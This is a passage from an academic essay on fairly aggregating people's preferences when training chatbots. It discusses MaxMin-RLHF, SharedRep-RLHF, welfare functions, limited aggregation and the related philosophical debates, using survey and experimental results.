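If the model underestimates how strongly some jurors object, its errors can change the verdict. Suppose three of 12 jurors would rate a threat 4 and the rest would rate it 0. The mean is 1, which is enough to mark the post toxic. If the model predicts 3 for each of those three jurors, the mean falls to 0.75 and the post stays up. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that taking the median of 100 juries doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake about most such jurors. The practitioner would see three moderate objections and couldn't tell that the jurors' actual objections were stronger.

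### Averaging accurate models of each person

A minority can get less than its proportional share even when the model of each person is perfect. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* for a proposal about self-driving cars. The proposal draws on the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It represents each person's preferences as a vector of weights on features such as how many people die or whether they are pedestrians. The car averages these vectors, uses the average weights to score each option as a weighted sum of its features, and chooses the option with the higher score. Scoring each option with each person's own weights and then averaging the scores gives the same answer, so the result also applies to a jury that compares options by their mean score.

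Feffer and colleagues assume two groups, with complete agreement inside each, and give every vector a length of 1. They also assume that the options differ evenly in all directions. The two groups then disagree on a share of choices equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180°. Among those contested choices, the minority's share of wins is

(angle between the average and the majority's vector) ÷ (angle between the two groups' vectors)

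Suppose the minority is 20 per cent of the population and the vectors are at right angles. The average then lies about 14° from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 14/90 of the contested choices, or roughly 16 per cent. Their formula gives these results for other cases:

| Angle between the groups | Choices they contest | Wins for a 20% minority | Wins for a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
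| 60° | 33% | 18% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 16% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 12% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% | 26% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority, because more of its vector then cancels against the majority's and less of it changes the direction of the average.

Whether this is unfair depends on the moral view. The 20 per cent minority wins a contested choice exactly when the difference in scores is more than four times as large for its members as for the majority. If those differences measured stakes, full aggregation would recommend the same result. Claim-by-claim comparison would give the minority every choice on which its members have more at stake, which is half of the contested choices whatever the group's size. But setting every vector's length to 1 assumes that everybody's preferences are equally strong overall, so a group with ten times as much at stake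 in every crash would win no more often. This is a fault on either view.

The minority can lose every contested choice if people misreport their preferences. In the right-angle case, suppose the 20 per cent minority reports its true vector. The majority can tilt its own report about 14.5° away from the minority's, which brings the average back to the majority's true preferences. The majority then wins every contested choice, and no other report would win the minority any of them. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever there is a stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group can gain by changing only its own report. When the groups are similar in size and nearly opposed, there may be no stable outcome. For a 40 per cent minority, that happens once the angle between the groups' true vectors reaches about 138°.

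They argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to lie in this setting, but the majority then wins every contested choice even when everyone is honest. Using one randomly chosen person's vector also removes the incentive, and it gives the minority its proportional share on average. That share depends only on the minority's size, not on whether its members would be slightly annoyed or killed.

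## MaxMin-RLHF and other rules that favour the worst-off

When developers average people's rewards, small groups tend to lose to large ones. One way to prevent this is to ignore group size and train the chatbot for whichever group it currently serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a separate reward model for each group. The method applies maximin, the rule of always favouring the worst-off, to groups instead of individuals.

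### Training for the lowest-scoring group

Developers rarely know which annotators belong together, so Chakraborty and colleagues work out the groups from the annotators' choices:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Put each annotator in the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all her choices taken together.
3. Refit each group's Bradley–Terry scores to the comparisons of its current members.
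4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

The chatbot then trains to maximise

(the lowest average reward of any group) − (the penalty for drifting from the base model)

In each round, the developers calculate every group's average reward and adjust the chatbot to raise the lowest one. When a different group becomes the lowest, they switch to raising that group's reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about training on a single reward. They compare the resulting chatbot with one trained only for a particular group, scoring both by that group's own reward. The group's shortfall is at least

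constant × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how far its choices differ from everyone else's. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so the minimum shortfall of a 20 per cent minority is four times that of the 80 per cent majority.

They call this an impossibility result, but its benchmark is demanding. If two groups want incompatible things, no single chatbot, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, can serve each group as well as a chatbot of its own would. The theorem is better read as a reason to expect small, unusual groups to lose the most.

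In the first experiment, the small language model GPT-2 wrote film reviews. Eighty per cent of the simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. The two preferences were easy to satisfy together because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone.

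The second experiment used the larger Tulu2-7B model and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from three pairs of groups with different preferences. The grouping procedure sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds. For one pair, a single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group predicted one group's choices 67 per cent of the time and the other's 70 per cent. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

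The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original model's, judging by each group's preferences in turn.

| | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Pair 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Pair 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

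MaxMin-RLHF beat the ten-to-one chatbot by 10 to 15 points for the second group in each pair, without doing worse for the first. However, it appears to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, its lead for the second group was 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, the two smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

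### When the worst-off group is small

The groups that most need protection often supply the least data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF came close to serving both groups equally only when the minority made up about 20 per cent of the data. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. For a group that supplies 1 per cent of the comparisons, the bound is about ten times what it would be if the group's model could learn from the whole dataset.

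Their remedy is to let all groups share one set of learned features. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with its own weights. Everyone's comparisons help identify the features, so the small group's data is needed mainly to estimate that group's weights.

They tested this on film reviews and on answers to school maths problems. In the maths task, the majority mostly wanted brief answers, while the minority mostly wanted guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A chatbot trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

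| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped minorities of every size tested on reviews, but only those of 10 per cent or less on maths. Once a group has enough data of its own, the shared features may restrict what its reward model can learn. The maths results look unstable, since MaxMin-RLHF's score fell when the minority grew from 1 to 5 per cent.

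The two groups shared an aim in both tasks (short reviews in one, correct answers in the other), which favours the remedy. A need found only in a tiny group will contribute little to the pooled fit. If hardly anyone outside that group cares about calorie figures, the model may not learn a feature for them.

Developers also need enough data to tell which group is worst off. In Mukherjee and colleagues' proof, the amount required is roughly proportional to the inverse fourth power of the gap between the groups, so halving the gap requires about 16 times as much data.

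### Being worst off and having the most at stake

Even with perfect data, favouring the worst-off is different from satisfying the strongest claim. Suppose response A gives each member of the majority 100 and each member of the minority 9, while response B gives them 50 and 10 respectively. Maximin picks B because its lowest value is 10, compared with 9 for A. On stakes alone, claim-by-claim comparison picks A, because choosing B would lose each member of the majority 50 and gain each member of the minority only 1.

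A claim is stronger when more is at stake for its holder, and also when its holder is worse off. We can account for both by converting welfare into a moral value that rises more slowly at higher levels. If moral value is the square root of welfare, each member of the majority loses about 2.9 under B and each member of the minority loses about 0.16 under A, so A still wins. If moral value is −1 divided by welfare, which gives much more priority to the badly off, the losses are 0.010 and 0.011, and B narrowly wins. Maximin would pick B even if the minority gained only a thousandth of a point.

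Maximin can also neglect people who have a great deal at stake but aren't worse off than others. In Profile 2, 98 people have 1 at stake in getting A, and two people have 10 at stake in getting B. These stakes could arise in two ways:

- B leaves everyone at 20, while A raises the 98 to 21 and lowers the two to 10. Maximin picks B.
- Everyone starts at 20. A raises the 98 to 21, and B raises the two to 30. Somebody is left at 20 either way, so maximin calls it a tie.

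Leximin, a common refinement of maximin, breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off people, then the next, until it finds a difference. It picks A in the case where everyone starts at 20, because A leaves two people at 20 and B leaves 98. Claim-by-claim comparison picks B in both cases.

In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) makes a related criticism of John Rawls, the best-known philosophical defender of priority for the worst-off. Otsuka argues that Rawls and his utilitarian opponents both overlook that it matters morally whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been.

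### Minimising the largest loss

A closer formal match to claim-by-claim comparison is to minimise the largest individual loss. A person's loss under a response is

(her welfare under the available response that is best for her) − (her welfare under this response)

The rule picks the response whose largest loss is smallest. In the example with 100 and 9, the largest loss is 1 under A and 50 under B, so the rule picks A. In Profile 2, the largest loss is 10 under A and 1 under B, so the rule picks B however well off people are to begin with. With two responses, a person's loss under A is her stake in getting B, so the rule always gives the same result as claim-by-claim comparison based on stakes alone.

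Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count?*, examines a version that also considers how badly off people are, by measuring losses in moral value. A council can either improve a park where Bob walks his dog or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea. Improving the park would leave Ann with a welfare of 49 and Bob with 52, while removing the wall would leave them with 79 and 48. Leximin favours the park because the worse-off person would have 49 rather than 48. If moral value is the square root of welfare, Ann loses 1.9 with the park and Bob loses 0.3 with the wall removed, so this version favours removing the wall because Ann's loss is larger. If Bob instead had 4 with the park and 0 without it, his loss would be 2, and this version would favour the park.

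Voorhoeve nevertheless rejects the rule, using a case in which 900 patients with a worsening disease live around the coast of an island. On one route, a driver treats them in order on days 1 to 900. On the other, she reaches the last patient on day 2 and everyone else two days later than on the first route. The rule picks the second route because the first makes the last patient wait 898 days longer than necessary, while the second delays each of the others by only two days. But the waits then run from 2 to 901 days instead of 1 to 900, so the longest wait is a day longer, as is the second-longest, and so on through all 900.

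This is a serious objection both to the formal rule and to comparing claims one at a time. Adding up the losses would favour the first route, but the total loss is smallest exactly when total moral value is highest, so the rule would become a form of full aggregation with extra weight for the badly off. Voorhoeve also points out that a person's loss depends on which options are available, which is inconvenient in practice because removing an option that nobody chose can change the winner, as it can with Borda scores.

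Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction when they train for the group whose choices a model predicts worst. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does this without a separate reward model and includes a setting that balances the worst group's prediction error against the average error. But some groups are hard to predict however good the model is. If a group splits evenly on every question, its error (the Bradley–Terry loss) can't fall below about 0.69. Training may then concentrate on that group and neglect another whose error could fall from 0.5 to almost nothing.

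*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) avoids this by using regret, which is each group's error minus the lowest error that group could have. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) notes that minimising the largest regret stops groups from getting undue weight merely because their data are noisy. In a numerical example from *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022), the predictor with the smallest worst-case error has a largest regret of 0.21, while another predictor has a largest regret of 0.03.

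### Comparing rewards between groups

Maximin requires a way to tell which group is worst off, and pairwise comparisons don't provide one. The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices only from the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change the predictions. Suppose one group's scores are 3 for A and 1 for B, and another's are 0 for A and 1 for B. The lowest score is 0 under A and 1 under B, so maximin picks B. If we add 5 to both of the second group's scores, its preferences stay the same, but the lowest score is now 3 under A and 1 under B, so maximin picks A.

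Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and address it by restricting the form rewards can take. This makes the comparison possible, but it doesn't show that a low score means low welfare. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the lowest-scoring group is the one whose ideal chatbot would vary its responses most. A chatbot's responses usually vary more when the gaps in reward are small, so the method may favour the group that cares least.

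Minimising the largest loss avoids the problem of the added constant. In the example, the first group loses 2 under B and the second loses 1 under A, with or without the constant. Like every other method of comparing stakes, the rule still needs a unit that means the same for everyone.

Like groupwise policies, MaxMin-RLHF can also miss individual objections within a group. Someone with a history of eating disorders might agree with the majority on 19 of her 20 comparisons and object only to calorie figures. The grouping procedure would probably put her with the majority, and her objection would barely change that group's average reward. The average also covers all prompts, so small benefits on many prompts can outweigh a severe harm on one. MaxMin-RLHF therefore protects the lowest-scoring group but still sums rewards within each group, which can override the same claims as pooling everyone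 together. Quantile scoring is at least based on the bottom of the whole distribution.

### From the sum to the minimum

The sum and the minimum are the two ends of a family of welfare functions:

*W* = the sum, over groups, of *b* × *u*^ρ / ρ

where *u* is a group's welfare, *b* is its share of the population, and log *u* replaces *u*^ρ / ρ when ρ is 0. When ρ is 1, *W* is the ordinary sum. When ρ is 0, maximising *W* is the same as maximising the Nash product, which multiplies the groups' welfare together instead of adding it. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the choice approaches maximin. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that the MaxMin-RLHF objective is a limiting case of a similar family.

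With three groups of equal size, these rules can choose three different responses:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 100 | 100 | 1 | **201** | 10,000 | 1 |
| Response Q | 70 | 60 | 10 | 140 | **42,000** | 10 |
| Response R | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 8,000 | **20** |

The parameter ρ sets how much extra weight the badly off get. When ρ is 1, a small gain to someone at 10 counts the same as an equal gain to someone at 100. It counts ten times as much when ρ is 0, and a hundred times as much when ρ is −1.

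Developers have begun to use rules from the middle of the family. *TriAlign* (2026) trains a language model partly on the sum of the logarithms of social groups' rewards, which is the Nash product in another form. Training on the minimum also may not be the best way to raise it. *APPA* (2026) tested chatbots on survey questions from several countries. Training on the lowest reward gave fairly even results across groups, but the worst-served group did less well than under a rule that adapted the groups' weights during training.

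For any fixed ρ, however, enough small gains can outweigh a large one. Suppose Jones, trapped in the transmitter room, has a welfare level of 1 if he has to wait and 20 if someone rescues him, while each viewer has a level of 100 with the match and 99 without it. Under the Nash product, with each person counted equally, the broadcast should continue if there are at least 299 viewers. The Nash product is therefore a form of full aggregation that favours the badly off. Only the minimum is unaffected by how many people are on each side, and it depends on how well off people are instead of how much they have at stake.

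### Which compromises people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose between options with the highest sum and options with the highest Nash product. Participants imagined that a local health department was considering three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives, or cut the cost of a visit. In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units, and participants chose the "best compromise".

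The participants were US workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk, 102 in each of four conditions. All had passed a chart-reading test that about 80 per cent of test-takers failed. One condition showed only numbers, and the others added an area chart showing the sum, a volume chart showing the product, or both.

| Chart shown | Chose the Nash product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the option both rules favoured, when they agreed |
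|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

Participants clearly preferred the option favoured by the Nash product to the one favoured by the sum. The charts probably didn't cause this, since the preference was strongest with the area chart, which was designed to represent the sum. Without a chart, only 42 per cent picked the option that both rules favoured. Guessing would have produced about 33 per cent, so many people may have struggled with the numbers.

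It is less clear that people favour the Nash product in particular. The main scenarios used benefits of 1, 51 or 101 and groups of equal size. Under those conditions the Nash product and leximin always rank proposals the same way, so the scenarios can't distinguish them. A sum with a moderate penalty for inequality also picked the same options as the Nash product. Moore and colleagues ran further scenarios with benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101, and report that people preferred the Nash product to the minimum where the two differed. The experiments are good evidence against the plain sum, at least among Americans who read charts well, but weaker evidence for any one alternative. Because they used three groups of equal size, they didn't test whether many small benefits can outweigh one large one, as surveys on life-saving choices do.

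Moore and colleagues describe the Nash product as contractualist because it comes from a model of bargaining, in which each party compares an agreement with what it would get if talks failed. They recognise that contractualism has many forms. They considered games in which parties take turns or form coalitions, but found that the results could depend on who went first or on how the parties divided the credit. They chose the Nash product because it always gives an answer and is the standard model of bargaining.

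But a group can have bargaining power without having a strong claim. In the example with 100 and 9, the Nash product favours A by 900 to 500 if both groups get nothing without an agreement. If the minority could get 8.5 elsewhere, its gains would be 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B, and B would win by 75 to 50. The minority then gets the option it prefers only because it has a good alternative. A contractualist like Scanlon asks whether each person has a reasonable objection, and having no alternative would normally make an objection stronger.

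### Deciding whose feedback to collect

Developers can also apply welfare weights before training, when they decide whose judgments to pay for. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who use an AI model to predict most people's preferences and can afford human labels for only some comparisons. If the model predicts some people's preferences badly, a chatbot trained on its labels may serve those people badly too.

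Their method gives each person a score for how accurately the training labels represent her preferences. It then repeatedly buys the label with the highest value, which is approximately

(expected reduction in error) × (the person's weight) × (her current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The weight lets developers favour a chosen group. The last term favours people whose preferences the labels currently represent badly, if ρ is below 1. Other AI models estimate the errors, because nobody knows the true answers in advance.

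Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, using existing labels in place of new human ones. With labels for 20 per cent of comparisons and ρ at 1, the average score was about 90 out of 100, compared with 85 when they chose labels at random. For the worst-represented tenth of people, the scores were about 87 and 82. A chatbot trained on the selected labels also predicted people's preferences better than one trained on randomly chosen labels.

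The welfare weights mattered less. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the population raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points, but lowered the average and the score of the worst-represented people. With equal weights, reducing ρ from 1 to −5 raised the score of the worst-represented tenth by at most 0.3 points, probably in part because the scores were already close together. Even at ρ = −5, someone with a score of 0.77 gets only about 1.8 times the priority of someone with a score of 0.90. After training, the results for different welfare settings varied by no more than 0.13 points on any measure.

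Here, the worst-off person is the one whose choices the AI predicts least accurately, regardless of what she has at stake. If the AI predicts nearly all of a woman's choices correctly but wrongly assumes that she wants calorie figures, her score stays high and she gets little priority. Developers could give her more weight, but they would first have to know that the figures could harm her.

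## A reward rule built on limited aggregation

Maximin ignores how many people are on each side, and a sum that favours the badly off still lets enough small gains outweigh a grave loss. Limited aggregation is meant to avoid both results. The reward rule described here is a thought experiment based on it. The rule assumes that people report their stakes honestly on a common scale, which is the hardest part to achieve.

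For each prompt, the developers would:

1. Ask everyone affected how much better or worse off they would be under each candidate response.
2. Find the strongest claim, and discard any competing claim less than one fifth as strong.
3. Add up the remaining claims for each response, and choose the response with the largest total.

These steps follow Aggregate Relevant Claims, with the threshold used for the three profiles.

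### Three responses that beat each other in a circle

Suppose an office canteen asks a chatbot for one weekly meal plan to serve 106 people, who all start out equally well off. Plan X leaves out calorie figures, and one person recovering from an eating disorder has 10 at stake in that. Plan Y avoids an ingredient that gives five other people migraines, and each of them has 4 at stake. Plan Z is slightly tastier for the remaining 100, who have 1 at stake each. (In practice the chatbot could probably write a plan that did all three. Suppose it can't.)

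| Plans on offer | Claims that count | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 10 for X, 20 for Y | Y |
| Y and Z | 20 for Y, 100 for Z | Z |
| X and Z | 10 for X, none for Z | X |
| X, Y and Z | 10 for X, 20 for Y, none for Z | Y |

Each claim to Z is a quarter as strong as a claim to Y, which is enough to count, but only a tenth as strong as the claim to X.

No reward model that gives each response a single score can express the three pairwise results. Y would need a higher score than X, Z a higher score than Y, and X a higher score than Z, so X would need a higher score than itself. More data or a larger model would not help. Each plan has one win and one loss, so fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these results would give all three the same score.

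The other two moral views avoid this problem here. Full aggregation can score the plans by their totals (10, 20 and 100), and claim-by-claim comparison can score them by the largest stake behind each (10, 4 and 1). Changing the threshold doesn't remove the problem for limited aggregation. With a threshold of one half, the rankings form a circle if one person has 10 at stake, two have 6 each and four have 4 each.

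### Scoring pairs or whole menus

A model that reads two responses together and predicts which should win can represent a circle of pairwise results. Nash learning trains chatbots with such a model. When all three plans are on offer, the rule always picks Y, but a chatbot trained this way would give each plan equally often. It would give the canteen plan Z a third of the time, although Z's supporters have no claims that count.

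Developers could instead use a model that scores each response relative to the full set of candidates. The simplest design would probably use the model to predict each person's stake in each candidate, and ordinary code to discard some stakes and add up the rest. A chatbot could then write several drafts, apply the rule and send the winner.

The result would depend on which drafts the chatbot wrote. The canteen would get Z if the chatbot wrote only Y and Z, but Y if it also wrote X, even though nobody gets X in either case.

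Voorhoeve answers an objection of this kind from the philosopher John Halstead and others. Suppose someone can prevent either a thousand cases of paraplegia or the loss of a finger by a billion people, and she isn't sure whether she could save one person's life instead. Under limited aggregation, she should save the fingers if she can't save the life, and prevent the paraplegia if she can save it. She therefore has reason to find out whether she can save someone she won't save either way, which seems perverse.

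Voorhoeve compares this to keeping a promise. A woman with a spare room may decline to take in an asylum seeker, because taking him in would go beyond her duty. Then a friend she once promised a long stay asks to visit. She may turn the friend away to house the asylum seeker, but not merely to have the place to herself. The friend's request changes what she may do even if she never grants it, so she has reason to check whether he has made it. Similarly, the person facing death limits which other claims may take priority over his. Voorhoeve thinks it would be disrespectful to let him die to save other people's fingers, but not to prevent many cases of paraplegia.

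This is a good answer to Halstead, but it doesn't justify relying on a random set of drafts. The person recovering from an eating disorder has 10 at stake whenever the chatbot *could* write plan X, whether or not it does. Developers who accept Voorhoeve's reasoning would have to search for the response that someone has the strongest claim to before applying the rule.

In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar proposes a version that depends less on which options are available. On his view, if a life far outweighs a finger, and the legs of enough people outweigh a life, then those legs far outweigh a finger even when nobody's life is at stake. Removing an option can still reverse some of his verdicts. When the claims form a circle, he treats the options as tied and chooses the one with the most total welfare. In the canteen case he would choose Z, so the person with 10 at stake would lose to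 a hundred people whose claims are each too weak to count against hers.

### Whether choices must be transitive

The circle violates transitivity, the principle that if one ought to choose Z over Y and Y over X, one ought to choose Z over X. Tomlin thinks this principle is plausible for judgments about which outcome is better but much less plausible for judgments about which option one ought to choose, so the circle may not be a mistake in itself.

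He shows that even a utilitarian can make cyclical choices. Three candidates compete for some good. Judging by everybody else's happiness, A should get it over B, and B over C. But C would be so unhappy to lose to A in particular that C should get it if only those two compete, which completes the cycle.

The utilitarian can remove the circle by describing the options more fully, since giving the good to A and upsetting C is different from giving it to A when C isn't competing. Supporters of limited aggregation can likewise distinguish choosing Z when X is available from choosing Z when it isn't. This may well rescue the moral view, but Z still couldn't have a single score, because its score would have to depend on which other options are available.

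### Which claim sets the threshold

In the canteen example, everyone who favours a given plan has the same amount at stake. But most responses help some people a lot and others a little, and Tomlin shows that the rule is ambiguous in such cases. A claim counts if it is strong enough relative to the "strongest competing claim", which could mean the strongest claim on the other side or the strongest claim anywhere in the decision. Tomlin calls this ambiguity the anchoring problem.

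His cases involve death, severe impairment and mild impairment. Severe impairment is relevant to death, and mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment.

Suppose the threshold for counting a claim depends on the strongest claim on the other side. Group A is one dying person, and Group B, which narrowly wins, is ten people facing severe impairment. Then one person facing mild impairment joins A, and a billion such people join B. The person who joined A counts because the strongest claim against her is a severe impairment, while the billion don't count because they compete with a death. Her claim can therefore tip the decision to A.

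Now suppose the threshold depends on the strongest claim anywhere. A lifeboat is heading to 100 people facing mild impairment instead of ten facing severe impairment. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the 100. The mild impairments no longer count, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the boat has to turn round.

The same thing can happen to a chatbot. If response A gives 100 people 1 each and response B gives five people 4 each, A wins by 100 to 20. If A also gave one more person 10, the hundred small claims would no longer count and B would win by 20 to 10, so the reward would penalise A for helping the person with the most at stake.

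Tomlin considers two repairs and finds a counterexample to each. If claims on different sides face different thresholds, equal claims get unequal treatment, and if all claims face the same threshold, adding a claim to a group can count against that group. He fears that no version can avoid both problems.

### Horton's dilemma and Hart's reply

In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Joe Horton raises a related problem that he considers fatal to limited aggregation. Hart disagrees in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024). Hart ranks four harms: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Two claims at one level balance one claim at the level above. A claim counts against claims up to two levels above it, so lost limbs count against a death but lost fingers don't.

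One part of the dilemma starts with a death on side A and a thousand lost fingers on side B, so A wins. Then a hundred people about to lose a limb join A, and five join B. Some versions of limited aggregation first compare B's five limbs with A's death. Once the limbs outweigh the death, the fingers can count too, and they outweigh A's hundred limbs. B now wins, although A gained twenty times as many people with the same claim. Hart agrees with Horton that this is unacceptable.

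The other side of the dilemma appears when a view avoids that result:

| Choice | Winner |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost limbs | 5 lost limbs |
| 100 paraplegias or 1,000 lost fingers | 1,000 lost fingers |
| 1 death and 100 paraplegias, or 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | 1 death and 100 paraplegias |

Two groups that each lost their pairing now win when combined against the two groups that beat them. Hart replies that no form of limited aggregation can avoid this. If the same four groups are paired differently, with the death against the fingers and the paraplegias against the limbs, the death and the paraplegias both win. Any verdict on the combined choice therefore conflicts with one set of pairings.

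Hart thinks this is tolerable because claims affect one another. In the same way, a football team can have the weaker player in every position and still win because its players work well together. Hart suggests matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The paraplegias then outweigh the limbs, which leaves nothing that can count against the death. This matching also deals with Tomlin's billion people, because the one mild impairment in A cancels out a mild impairment in B, and B still wins narrowly.

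In another of Horton's examples, someone saves groups of people by pressing one button from each of two pairs. He argues that it would be absurd if the right choice depended on whether her arms were long enough to press both buttons at once. Hart answers that her reach is irrelevant, because the two choices count as one decision only if making one restricts the other.

Chatbot training often links choices in this way. An adjustment that makes a chatbot more likely to quote numbers may affect meal plans, medical questions and tax advice together. Training adds up the rewards from these conversations, which assumes that two winning options together are better than the two losing options together. If Hart is right, that assumption can fail when the choices are linked, and training could favor the wrong policy even if the reward for each conversation is correct.

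### How many people share the intuitions

Much of the case for limited aggregation rests on people's reactions to examples, so it matters how common those reactions are. The survey mentioned earlier, in which most answers fitted limited aggregation, drew mainly on people interested in philosophy. In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) put similar questions to a representative sample of 389 people in the UK.

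Participants advised a health-system director who could fund only one of two cures. They considered a cure for a fatal disorder against a cure for paraplegia, and then against a cure for a nail disease that caused minor discomfort. For each pair, the researchers first asked which cure to fund if each would help 100 people. They then asked those who chose the fatal disorder how many people the other cure would have to help to be equally worth funding. Participants could answer "no number".

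To the researchers' surprise, 44 per cent of the sample did not always favour the more severe condition when the groups were equal in size, although full aggregation, claim-by-claim comparison and limited aggregation all require this. Among the other 56 per cent, more than half gave answers that fit limited aggregation, and one fifth gave answers that fit full aggregation. Limited aggregation was therefore more popular, with at least 28 per cent of the whole sample compared with about 11 per cent for full aggregation, but it fell short of a majority.

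Luptakova and Voorhoeve also review older surveys with a similar pattern. In a study of 42 university students, about 40 per cent said that no number of people cured of a nearly harmless cyst would match the benefit of saving ten lives. Only 5 per cent said this about a benign growth that caused debilitating headaches. In an American sample of 827 people, 40 per cent would always cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than up to a million people of a paralysed foot. The figure was 7 per cent when the alternative was curing paraplegia.

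The wording of such questions greatly affects the answers. In the American research, 12 per cent of respondents refused to rank two groups of equal size when reminded that one group would go untreated, and 43 per cent refused when asked which group would benefit more. Developers who polled annotators on how to combine their claims could expect similar swings.

There is also some evidence that doesn't come from surveys. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked capping teeth above treating appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and the public was outraged. Voorhoeve counts this in favour of limited aggregation, though compassion for the people who would die might also explain the outrage. In *Balancing small against large burdens* (2018), he considers two explanations of why people resist adding up small burdens, one that would support their view and one that would discredit it. The surveys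 show that full aggregation is unpopular, at least for medical care, but they can't show that it is wrong.

### Grave harms at low probability

Developers set a reward rule before the conversations take place, so they seldom know whom a response will harm. Suppose calorie figures benefit each of a million users by 1 unit, but each user also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a relapse that would harm her by 1,000 units.

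Limited aggregation leads to opposite conclusions depending on when we measure the stakes. If we go by each person's prospects in advance (ex ante), everyone gains 1 and has an expected loss of 0.01. Nobody has a claim against the figures, so the chatbot should include them. If we go by what actually happens to people (ex post), about ten users lose 1,000 each. Everyone else's gain is a thousandth of that, too little to count, so the chatbot should leave the figures out.

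Lazar finds serious problems with both approaches. Suppose we can save one man from a 50 per cent risk of death, or save each of a great many people from a risk of 1 in 10 million. On the ex ante approach, their risks are too small to count against his. We would have to save him even if there were so many others that thousands of them would die. The ex post approach is too strict about everyday risks. If enough people drive to the shops for popcorn, somebody will die in an accident, and on this approach no amount of popcorn could count against that death.

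Lazar therefore proposes a hybrid. Only a person's prospects in advance can give her a claim, but other people's likely outcomes can defeat it. Whether she has a claim depends on how much risk she would have to accept to prevent those outcomes. A man facing a 90 per cent risk of death would not have to accept it to prevent any number of headaches, so he keeps his claim. But if one unknown person in a billion will die, nobody has such a claim, and we may choose whatever gives the best expected total.

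Under the hybrid, the chatbot could include calorie figures for the million users, since none of them faces a large risk. If a user mentioned a history of eating disorders, her risk would be much higher and she could have a claim to protection. This seems sensible, but it might reward companies for not finding out who is vulnerable. Lazar answers that claims depend on what the decision-maker knew or should have known. A company that could easily ask users whether they want the figures can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know.

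Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, describes a problem that doesn't depend on how people feel about risk. To adapt it to the canteen, suppose the chatbot will be able to offer only two of the three plans, and each pair is equally likely. If it follows limited aggregation, it chooses Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Each plan then has a one in three chance of being chosen, and the same is true if the chatbot reverses all three choices.

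Suppose the opposite policy delivers the plan slightly sooner. Everyone's chance of getting the plan they want stays the same, but the wait is shorter, so all 106 people would vote for it. A chatbot that followed limited aggregation in every pair would choose a policy that gives everyone worse prospects. That violates ex-ante Pareto, the premise Harsanyi used to argue for summing. To keep the premise, supporters of limited aggregation would have to accept that an action can be wrong before they know the facts, even though it would be right whatever the facts turned out to be.

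### One rule for many conversations

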